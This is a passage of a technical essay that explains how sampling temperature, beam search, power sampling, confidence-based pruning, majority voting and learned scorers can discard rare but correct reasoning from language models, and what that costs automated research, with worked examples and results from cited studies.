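# Self-guided search that discards unusual correct reasoning, and its cost for automated research

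## How a model searches for an answer, and three ways a valid line is lost

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a hard problem, it writes out reasoning and then an answer. Users often have it try many times, because one attempt may succeed where another fails, and they then need a way to choose which attempts to continue or keep. Self-guided search makes this choice using the probability the model gives to a line of reasoning, its confidence in an answer, how often its attempts agree, or how highly it rates its own work.

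Such procedures raise scores on many tests of mathematics and programming, but they also favour familiar reasoning. They may discard unusual correct reasoning, meaning valid lines of reasoning to which the model assigns low probability. This hardly matters for a textbook exercise, since the standard solution works, but it could matter much more in research, where people have usually tried the standard solution already.

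### Sampling and temperature

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A rollout is one complete response produced this way, including both the reasoning and the answer. Its likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so a proof that needs a single 1% token has a likelihood of at most 1%, and a proof that needs two has a likelihood of at most 0.01%.

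Temperature, written T, controls how far the draw favours the top candidates. The software divides every score by T before applying softmax:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a step has two candidate tokens, at 90% and 10% when T = 1, the weaker one falls to about 1.2% at T = 0.5 and rises to 25% at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Many set-ups also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. A valid line that needs a token outside that set will never appear, however many rollouts anyone draws.

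Repeated attempts differ mainly because the model samples tokens at random, and an early difference affects every token after it. Attempts can differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together in a batch. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks.

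The best temperature depends on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. The best temperature for a small version of Codex was 0.2 with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred. Only one of the hundred attempts has to succeed, so the greater variety at a higher temperature helps.

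Raising the temperature does not always help, though. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 rollouts per problem from small open-weight models at each of a dozen temperatures. One problem, from the American contest AIME, asks how many zeros sin(7π sin 5x) has between 0 and 2π. Essentially the only workable method is to set sin 5x = k/7 and count the solutions for each whole number k from −7 to 7. Two rollouts used this method at temperature 0.7. None did at 0.9, where typical attempts guessed from a list of approximate crossing points. This difference is weak evidence, because even if the true rate were 2 in 1,024, about one batch in seven would contain no rollouts that used the method. The results across the whole contest that year are a little stronger. Increasing the rollouts from 1,024 to 13,312 at one temperature solved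 no more problems, once a GPT-5 check of the reasoning had removed lucky guesses. Spreading the rollouts over many temperatures solved two more of the thirty problems (6.67%).

Users of several leading commercial models can no longer run this experiment. Anthropic rejects requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 5, and Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward. Google Cloud had already advised leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0, warning that lower values might cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics. Users of these models can now get varied answers mainly by repeating requests or changing the prompt. Most of what researchers know about temperature comes from open models.

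### Who picks the winner

The alternative to self-guided search is an outside check, which tests correctness without relying on the model's own evaluation. Examples are a unit test, a known answer or a proof checker. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same problems. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of them with a single attempt. When they sampled 100 attempts per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used unit tests to choose among the attempts instead, it solved 77.5%.

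The same unit tests were used to choose and to grade the programs, so 77.5% is the ceiling for any method of choosing among those attempts. The gap means that on a third of the problems, about 54, the hundred attempts included a working program but ranking by the model's own likelihood put a failing one first. The form of the score also mattered, since with another version of Codex, ranking by total log-probability, which penalises every extra token, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

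A model can also grade its own work in words. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 responses to each problem, then asked the same model repeatedly whether each response was correct and averaged the verdicts. They selected the highest-rated response, using head-to-head comparisons to settle near-ties. The procedure used no known answers, so the search was still self-guided. But it relied on the model's verdicts rather than on likelihood, and the two can favor different responses.

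### Improbable for the model, or new to the world

People call a line of reasoning "unusual" when it is improbable for a particular model or when it is novel, meaning absent from all earlier human or machine work. A line can easily be improbable without being novel, as contest problems show. The solution to the AIME problem about zeros uses school trigonometry, yet Qwen3-4B, the model in that test, almost never wrote it.

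The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a route that people are unlikely to take may be probable for a model. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The construction draws on algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, even the few mathematicians who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to follow so tedious a path with no hint that it would work, whereas trial and error is easier for an AI system. The result was novel and the route unlikely for people, but neither fact determines how probable the route was for the model. OpenAI treated that as a separate question and, after verifying the proof, measured how often its models succeed on the problem with varying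 amounts of computation.

Few announcements include such a measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls announced AI solutions to open problems "a numerator without a denominator", because developers seldom disclose how many problems their systems attempted or how many tries each one took. It adds that some solutions may already have existed in the literature, and so in the training data. Readers cannot tell from the announcement alone whether a famous success was a one-in-a-million rollout or something the model produces on every third try.

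The inference fails in the other direction too. If a training method makes a model's rarer solutions to contest problems disappear, it has narrowed the model, but people already knew those solutions. We would need evidence about new discoveries to tell whether the method also leads to fewer of them.

### Generation, selection and training

A valid line can go missing at generation, at selection or in training.

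A valid line of reasoning can be lost at generation if the model never samples it, and no judge, however good, can then recover it. The model may give the line so little probability that it is unlikely to appear in any practical number of rollouts. A line with probability 0.001, for example, needs about 693 rollouts for an even chance of appearing at least once. A low temperature can make an unlikely line even rarer, and nucleus sampling can exclude it altogether.

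At selection, the search discards a valid line it has already generated. One AIME problem in Zhao and colleagues' study shows this with finished answers. Of 200 rollouts, one reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, so a majority vote returns 1. The model's own ratings favored the correct response, scoring it 98%, compared with 76% for the best-rated wrong answer and 36% for the most popular one. In a single run over the fifteen AIME problems, voting found four correct answers and self-rating found eight. A self-guided search can therefore keep or discard a rare valid line, depending on which of the model's signals it uses.

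Selection can also strike half-finished lines. Many systems build a tree of partial solutions, score the branches, and drop the weak ones to save computation. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, illustrate the danger with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 7, 8, 8, suppose an evaluator scores three possible next states:

| State after one step | Evaluator's score | Can it reach 24? |
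|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 7, 8, 2 | 80 | No |
| 4, 7, 1 | 76 | Yes: 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24 |

A rule that keeps the top two deletes the only solution. The scores in this example are invented, but Qian and colleagues also measured the effect in route planning, where the task is to find the shortest tour of 50 points. At what they call conflict points, the best continuation ranked about fifth on average, even though they had averaged 16 separate scores for each candidate. Keeping the top four removed it at 64.4% of those points, and keeping the top six removed it at 39.1%. These rates apply only to conflict points, not to every decision in a search. They do show that scoring candidates repeatedly is a weak remedy, because averaging reduces random noise but not a consistent bias.

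A search usually can't recover a deleted branch within the same run, and long reasoning gives it many chances to delete a valid one. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses search under a process reward model, a learned scorer that rates partial reasoning, and shows that the risks at each step compound. If a search keeps a valid branch with probability 0.95 at each of 20 steps, the branch has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of surviving to the end, so a scorer that rarely errs at any single step can still lose most valid solutions.

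When developers reward some of a model's rollouts or train the model to imitate them, those rollouts become more likely and others become less likely, because probabilities add up to one. This is called sharpening when the responses that gain probability were already likely. A line of reasoning that was rare before training may then be too rare to sample. Because training changes the model itself, the effect carries over to every later search with that model, whereas a bad selection rule affects only one search, which the user can run again with a different rule.

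### Counting solved problems with pass@k

The usual measure of what a model can reach in several tries is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that a random set of k of those attempts contains a success. Putting the observed rate c/n into the simple formula gives values that are too low on average. With one success in 200 attempts and k = 100, it gives 39%, while the unbiased estimate is 50%.

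A base model is one that has been pretrained on text but not trained further on tasks or with rewards. Such a model might solve problem A with probability 0.5 and problem B with probability 0.01. Developers might then train it further, raising its probability of solving A to 0.95 and lowering its probability of solving B to 0.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% |
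| Pass@1 after training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Pass@5 before training | 96.9% | 4.9% | 50.9% |
| Pass@5 after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pass@256 before training | 100% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Pass@256 after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model solves nearly twice as many problems as the base model. With five attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, and with 256 it solves almost all the problems while the trained model still solves only half. The trained model is therefore the better choice for one quick answer, while the base model is better for a hard problem when there is a large budget and an outside check that can identify a correct answer.

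The same crossing can occur in real training runs. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw much the same picture of two problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one run, they saw pass@1 rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

The example is cleaner than any measurement could be, because zero successes in 256 attempts do not establish that p is zero. At p = 0.0001, 256 attempts would usually find nothing, while 10,000 would produce at least one success 63% of the time. Pass@k also counts solved problems rather than lines of reasoning, so it may not change at all if a problem has two valid solutions and training eliminates the rarer one. Solution coverage, the share of a problem's distinct valid solutions that appear in a fixed number of samples, would fall.

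### The case for favouring the familiar

Text that a model finds unlikely is mostly slips, non sequiturs and false starts, and even on problem B, 99 attempts in 100 fail. A guide that prunes unlikely lines therefore usually saves effort. Codex improved from 37.7% to 44.5% just by preferring likely programs, and voting over 200 rollouts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on a standard mathematics test from 426 to 460 out of 500. Pruning also saves money. On one search system, with a margin set to protect valid branches, Qian and colleagues cut requests by about 19% and tokens by about 24% on tasks where the search ended naturally.

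Averages like these come mostly from problems the model can already solve, which makes it harder to see what happens to the few improbable lines that are right. Wu and colleagues looked separately at easy and hard problems and measured entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is confident. On an easy contest problem, correct rollouts had clearly lower entropy than wrong ones, so a filter that discards unconfident rollouts would have helped. On a hard problem with 2 correct rollouts out of 1,024, the correct ones did not consistently have lower entropy. Two rollouts are too few to establish a rule, but the same filter could have discarded the only correct reasoning the model produced on that problem.

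## Generation steered by likelihood or confidence

The simplest way to steer a model by likelihood is greedy decoding (sampling at temperature 0), which picks the most probable token at each step. It chooses each token without considering the ones that will follow, so it can miss even the most likely complete response.

Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and only one possible continuation. Opening B has a probability of 60% and splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete response through B has a probability of 30%. Greedy decoding always takes B, so it never produces the most likely complete response, which starts with A.

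### Beam search and low temperature

Beam search keeps up to K partial responses at a time. At each step, it extends each one by every possible next token, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps the K extensions with the highest totals. With K = 1 this is greedy decoding. With K = 2 it finds the 40% response in the example, and a large enough K would find the most likely response to any prompt.

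That response is often bad. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, list earlier findings that beam search produces repetitive text and that quality falls as the beam widens. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, compared decoding methods on two sets of arithmetic problems and one of sports questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A beam of ten scored below greedy decoding in all nine pairings of model and task, usually by about a point. If a line starts with an improbable token, beam search usually drops it within a few tokens, however probable its later steps would have been. Beam search can also use a score other than likelihood. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, steer the beam with a predictor trained on the model's internal activations.

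Low-temperature sampling is a softer version of greedy decoding. It still compares each token only with the alternatives at the same position. No token's probability falls to exactly zero, but the reductions multiply along a line of reasoning. At T = 0.25, a token with a probability of 10% and a single alternative at 90% falls to about 0.015%. A proof that needs two such tokens would appear in one rollout in 100 at T = 1, but in only about one in 43 million at T = 0.25.

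### Raising whole responses to a power

Power sampling sharpens complete responses instead of single tokens. If p(x) is the likelihood of response x, the power distribution is

q(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_y p(y)^α, with α > 1,

where the sum runs over every possible response y. Temperature T also amounts to an exponent, α = 1/T, and people often assume that the two methods are the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that they are not. Low temperature adds up the likelihoods of everything that could follow a token and then raises the total to the power α. The power distribution raises each complete response to the power α first and adds up afterwards.

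In the example with two openings and α = 4, low temperature weighs 0.4^4 against 0.6^4, while the power distribution weighs 0.4^4 against 0.3^4 + 0.3^4:

| Response | Unsharpened | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| Through B, first continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| Through B, second continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |

Low temperature makes the most likely response less common here, while the power distribution makes it more common. Karan and Du think the power distribution helps reasoning because some tokens look good on average but lead only to weak continuations.

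The power distribution also makes the result depend on wording. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of using one method, spread evenly over ten wordings, and a 20% chance of using another method that it always words the same way. At α = 4, the second method becomes about 26 times as likely as the first. So a valid method that the model uses more often can become less likely than a rarer one because it can be written in many ways.

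To see what sharpening does to a rare line, take three routes to an answer, each with a single wording:

| Route | Share before | Share at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 50% | 87% |
| Middle | 30% | 11% |
| Rare | 20% | 2% |

Sharpening lowers accuracy from 50% to 13% if only the top route is wrong, and raises it from 70% to 89% if only the middle route is wrong. On a benchmark, the second case would look like a clear success. But the rare route is correct in both cases, and its probability falls to 2%. The chance that sixteen rollouts include it at least once drops from 97% to 30%.

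In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured entropy along the responses of three small models and found long, nearly deterministic stretches broken by small clusters of uncertain tokens. Raising a probability close to 100% to a power changes almost nothing, so the power distribution departs from the original model mainly at the uncertain clusters. An unusual line of reasoning would also branch off at these clusters.

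### Power sampling in practice

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by trial and error. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there to the end of the block, and decides whether to keep the rewrite. It accepts a new version x′ in place of x with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α · r(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · r(x′ | x)]},

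where r(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. A likelier rewrite usually wins, and a less likely one sometimes survives. After ten such attempts the program moves on to the next block. On contest mathematics the whole procedure used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared it with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, which here trained the model on mathematics problems with known answers. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model:

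| Method | Contest mathematics | Programming | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling roughly matched reinforcement learning without training or an outside check. Low-temperature sampling alone gave 19 of the 25 points gained on mathematics. The largest reported margin over GRPO, nearly 60 points on programming with another model, is weak evidence for power sampling because GRPO had lowered that model's score below its starting point.

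Karan and Du also measured pass@k on the mathematics problems. GRPO's curve levelled off as k grew, while power sampling stayed above the base model at small k and matched it at high k. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern for a faster sampler, with up to 16 attempts. This is good evidence that power sampling did not make problems unsolvable as GRPO seemed to. It is weaker evidence about rare lines of reasoning, because pass@k counts solved problems and not the different solutions to each one.

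In the three-route example, α = 4 made the rare route nine times less likely, so some loss at high k would be expected. The loss may be missing because the samplers never reach their target distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined three of the samplers and concluded that all three mostly keep the most likely candidates. At high α, Karan and Du's sampler accepted a rewrite almost only when it raised the likelihood. The sampler from *Power-SMC* (2026) grows many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the most weight. It started with 64 responses but had the equivalent of only about eight within 64 tokens, and the final set traced back to six distinct beginnings.

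Talwar and colleagues then tried a much cruder rule, close to beam search. They ran 16 low-temperature rollouts in parallel, and every 64 tokens they discarded the twelve with the lowest likelihood and replaced them with copies of the other four. On contest mathematics, this came within about a point of Power-SMC for all three models they tested. The gains from power sampling may therefore depend little on the power distribution itself.

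Talwar and colleagues tested the effect of the true target by training three models towards it, using each model's own log-likelihood as the reward. One model improved on both tests, scoring 78.4% on mathematics compared with 75.4% at low temperature. Another gained about two points on mathematics but did worse than with Power-SMC. The third collapsed into giving answers that were far too short. Every added token lowers the likelihood of a response, so a sampler that follows the target closely favours short answers over long, careful derivations, even when each step of the derivation is probable. Existing samplers avoid this failure because they approximate the target badly.

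### How mild sharpening can find more

The same experiments complicate the case against sharpening. For the model that improved, a mild exponent of 1.5 raised pass@k at large k above that of the unsharpened model, while stronger exponents lowered it. Sharpening cannot make a line of reasoning possible if it had zero probability, so the mild version must have made some rare correct lines more common.

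This can happen because most rare text is wrong in its own way. Suppose that on some problem a model takes the one correct route 1% of the time, makes one common mistake 10% of the time, and makes each of 890 other mistakes 0.1% of the time. The correct route is rare but still ten times as likely as any one of those 890 mistakes.

| Exponent | Correct route | Popular mistake | All slips together | Chance that 100 rollouts include the correct route |
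|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 63% |
| α = 1.5 | 1.6% | 52% | 46% | 81% |
| α = 4 | 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.001% | 1% |

Mild sharpening moves probability mostly away from the slips, and some of it goes to the correct route. Once the slips have become unlikely, further sharpening moves probability to the popular mistake from everything else, including the correct route. With unlimited rollouts, all three settings would eventually find the correct route, but with a hundred, the mild setting is clearly the best.

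The right exponent, α, depends on the problem. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that when α is near 1, sharpening moves the distribution by approximately (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-likelihood across responses. That variance differs greatly between problems, so the same α can barely change the distribution for one problem and nearly collapse it for another. They also found that α = 4 can raise the total probability of correct responses while concentrating it on a narrow set of very likely ones. Pass@k does not reflect this narrowing. Majority votes became less accurate after sharpening in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points, because the strongest wrong answer could gain even more probability than the correct one.

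### Stopping or branching when confidence drops

Confidence-guided methods do not need the likelihood of the whole response. They watch how sure the model is as it writes. DeepConf, the method of *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), computes the confidence of each token as

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(v_i),

where v_1 to v_k are the k most probable candidates at that position. The score is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities and very negative logarithms. With k = 2, a 99% to 1% split scores 2.3 and an even split scores 0.7. The score describes the whole choice, so it is the same whichever of the two tokens the model goes on to write.

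DeepConf averages these scores over a moving window. It first writes 16 complete rollouts and rates each by its least confident window. In the stricter setting, the threshold is the lowest rating among the top tenth, which is one or two rollouts. DeepConf then stops any new rollout as soon as a window falls below the threshold, even if the model would have become confident again afterwards. The rollouts that finish are combined in a confidence-weighted vote. A stopped rollout has no answer, so an outside check applied at the end could not recover it.

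There is reason to expect steering by confidence to work most of the time. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) shows example rollouts from two models in which correct reasoning settles early at high confidence, while wrong reasoning runs longer and its confidence fluctuates. However, a correct but unfamiliar step may look like wrong reasoning.

DeepLook (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite, exploring more when confidence drops. It writes one main line in segments and compares each segment's confidence with that of the last few. If confidence has dropped, it deletes the new segment and starts 64 alternatives from the point just before it. It extends each alternative some way and ranks them by their average confidence over that stretch. The best one becomes the new main line, some of the others run to completion and are included in the vote,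 and it discards the rest. Which alternatives survive therefore still depends on confidence.

On four mathematics contests and four models, DeepLook matched or beat the accuracy of the stricter DeepConf in 12 of 16 comparisons and used 87% fewer tokens. Each contest had only 30 problems, so the accuracy difference could be chance, but the reduction in tokens is clear. Looking further ahead seemed to help. On one contest, extending the preview from one segment to sixteen raised accuracy from 73.3% to 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

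The advantage disappeared on graduate-level science questions, where one model scored 64.6% with DeepLook and 71.7% with DeepConf. Yang and colleagues found cases in which the model made up a fact and then reasoned from it. These continuations ranked high because they were confident and consistent. Correct reasoning from an obscure fact could rank below them if the model generated that fact with less confidence.

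### Correct lines that ranked low

Most of the evidence so far concerns averages, but Luo and colleagues directly examined lines of reasoning ranked below the most probable one. They selected 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test on which the model's most probable line gave a wrong answer. For each problem, they made the model start with its second most probable first token, then its third, and so on, and continue greedily from there.

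| Rank of the first token | Correct answers out of 100 | Answer confidence when correct | Answer confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 8 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 3rd | 2 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 4th | 13 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 5th | 23 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 10th | 44 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

A search that kept the top five openings would have solved at most 46 of these problems, even if no two openings solved the same one. The tenth opening alone solved 44. An example from a different test shows why the top-ranked openings do so badly. When the model was asked what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War are instances of, its top three openings all led to some version of "diplomatic initiatives". The correct answer, historical wars, appeared at the eighth opening. The most probable openings led to nearly the same mistake, so trying more of them added little.

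The confidence columns give the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each token of the answer, averaged over the answer. When the model had reasoned its way to a correct answer, it was far more confident than when it was wrong. Ranking by the first token would have discarded lines of reasoning that ranking by confidence in the answer would have kept. Luo and colleagues use this in their method, which spreads its openings over ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. With one model, going back to consecutive ranks cut accuracy from 21.8% to 17.5%.

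These are easy problems that people solve in standard ways, and the researchers chose cases where the first choice had failed, so we cannot estimate from the table how often such losses occur. The model was also not told to reason step by step, so some lower-ranked openings may have succeeded because they began a worked solution, while the top-ranked one went straight to an answer.

A second piece of direct evidence comes from masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. The usual rule is to start with the position where the model is most confident. Kim and No (2026) tested this rule in *The Confidence Shortcut* on tasks with a known logical order. In one task, a small model had to mark which cells of a maze lie on the path from start to goal. A cell in a long corridor is hard to judge from its immediate surroundings, because the corridor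 may lead to a distant dead end. A safe procedure is to eliminate dead ends one after another until only the path remains.

On mazes with the longest corridors, the model solved 93.0% when it filled in cells in order of its confidence. Two training methods that concentrate on the predictions a model already finds easy, or on the order its confidence would choose, lowered this to 56.0% and 67.5%. When all three models filled in cells in the order of dead-end elimination, they solved 100.0%, 100.0% and 98.5%, so they had the ability to solve these mazes but the confidence order prevented it.

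Kim and No saw the same thing in LLaDA-8B, a large diffusion model, on 200 long additions in which a carry had to pass through 28 columns. Filling in digits by confidence failed on 8.5% of them, while working from right to left solved them all. On Sudoku, however, filling in by confidence beat a random order, and one of the two training methods improved the results further, presumably because a confident cell in Sudoku is usually one that the grid already determines. The maze result does not carry over directly to the language models in the rest of this section, which write from left to right, but it does show that a model can be confident about a step before it has computed what the step depends on.

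### When likelihood is a fair proxy for correctness

Zenn and Geiping give a formula for when the power distribution improves accuracy on a single question. As α rises, accuracy rises if correct responses have a higher average log-likelihood than wrong ones, and falls if they have a lower one. Whether sharpening helps overall therefore depends on how often correct responses have the higher average.

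The study measured how likelihood related to correctness for eight decoding methods on six tests. Across different questions in the same test, likelihood was often a good sign of correctness, especially in mathematics. The main exception was a test of following instructions, on which base models were more often wrong when likelihood was high. But a search has to choose among responses to the same question, and there the correlation was often weak and was negative as often as positive. Adjusting a method's settings to raise likelihood almost always worked, but it did not reliably improve accuracy.

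The relation was stronger where the model was already more accurate without steering. Steering towards likely responses removes occasional errors with little harm on questions the model mostly gets right, because its likely responses to them are mostly correct. When the model mostly gets a question wrong, its likeliest response may well be a common mistake, and steering more strongly towards likely text then makes the correct reasoning harder to find.

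## Choosing among attempts by vote or by a learned scorer

A search can also sample many complete rollouts and return the most common final answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. The vote depends only on the final answers, so an unusual derivation of a common answer counts as much as any other. Voting can discard an unusual line of reasoning when few other rollouts reach the same answer.

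### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The other 50% of its attempts scatter over so many wrong answers that none can win a vote.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The vote returns the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 97% | 29% |
| 64 | over 99.9999% | 13% |
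| 256 | practically 100% | 1% |

Like mild sharpening, taking sixteen votes helps because scattered mistakes no longer affect the result, but adding more votes only makes the most common mistake more likely to win. With 64 attempts, at least one is almost always correct (pass@64 is almost 1), yet the vote returns the wrong answer about seven times in eight.

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. Rollouts from one model are separate random draws, but they all share that model's misconceptions. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting can lock in a wrong answer when the errors of language models are highly correlated. Some training methods reward a model for matching its own majority answer, which could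 build such an error into the model.

Real votes do settle this way. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of votes from 200 to 1,000, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 4 to 3 out of 15 AIME problems and stayed at 460 out of 500 on the standard mathematics test. On AIME, 50 votes were as accurate as 10,000.

### Recovering a correct minority

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often a vote discards a correct answer. They gave 150 contest questions to three open reasoning models and sampled 16 responses to each. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, while the correct answer appeared among the responses in 87.7%. The vote therefore discarded a correct answer in about 9% of cases, and in about 12% the model had not produced one. The study compared only final answers, so some of the discarded correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

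Ma and Zhang then tried to overturn wrong votes with eight more responses, accepting a new answer only if enough of them agreed on it. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result. Having the model write and run programs worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. But a rule like this still requires agreement, and in the example above, the correct answer would appear five or more times in eight new attempts only about 1% of the time.

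A model can instead read the attempts and compare their reasoning. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, AggLM, to do this. AggLM receives a problem with eight attempted solutions and writes a final solution, which may combine parts of several attempts. During training, it earned a reward when its answer matched the known answer. The training data included every group of attempts in which the majority answer was wrong, plus half as many groups in which it was right.

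The table shows accuracy on four contests of 30 problems each. Qwen3-1.7B generated the attempts, and the reward model, a learned scorer with 72 billion parameters, picks one of the eight attempts.

| Contest | One attempt | Vote | Reward model | AggLM | Any of the eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 56.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
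| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

AggLM closed about a third of the gap between the vote and the last column. It also beat the vote on attempts from the stronger Qwen3-8B, by 0.8 to 8.4 points. The gains were largest when even the most common answer had few votes. When most attempts agreed, AggLM did about as well as the vote, so it helps less when the correct answer is rare and most attempts share the same mistake.

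Any method that overrules majorities will also overrule some correct ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests AgentAuditor, a system that examines the reasoning of several AI agents. On problems from the AMC, another American contest, AgentAuditor found the correct answer in 82% of the cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, and kept the correct answer in 92% of the cases where the majority was right. At those rates, it beats voting only if correct majorities are less than about ten times as common as correct minorities. They were about eight times as common in Ma and Zhang's data, which came from other models and contests, so the net gain might be small.

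### Scoring half-finished solutions

Step-level beam search selects among partial solutions, whereas voting and aggregation happen after the attempts are complete. The model writes K candidates for the first step of a solution, a learned scorer ranks them, and the software keeps the top b. The model then extends each of those in K/b different ways, which makes K partial solutions again, and the cycle repeats until b solutions are complete. With K = 64 and b = 8, the search discards 56 of the 64 partial solutions at every step.

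In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this search with two kinds of scorer. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. To train this model, they had the generating model write 50 or 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by its final answer. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and predicts whether each step is correct.

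A process reward model can give high scores to steps that lead nowhere. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a step which merely restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. An outcome value model avoids this, but it can work against unusual reasoning even when its estimates are accurate, because it predicts how often the model generating the reasoning will finish correctly from a given point. If that model seldom completes a sound but unfamiliar approach, the approach gets a low score and the search drops it.

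### Search that falls behind plain sampling

Yu and colleagues tested two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and the harder contest problems of MATH. They compared a search that ends with b complete solutions to b independent rollouts, measuring coverage, which is pass@k averaged over problems. The search considered 8b candidates at every step, so it had far more to choose from than plain sampling did.

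With one sample, search beat plain sampling, and its lead on GSM8K was over 20 points when guided by the process reward model. Plain sampling had moved ahead at 16 samples and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search guided by the outcome value model at 4 samples and led by about 20 points at 32. Its lead over search guided by the process reward model was nearly 30 points at 32 samples.

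The next table gives search's lead over plain sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Problems in MATH range from Level 1, the easiest, to Level 5. For the last column, Yu and colleagues trained the generator and the scorer without any Level 5 problems.

| Scorer and samples | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
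| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
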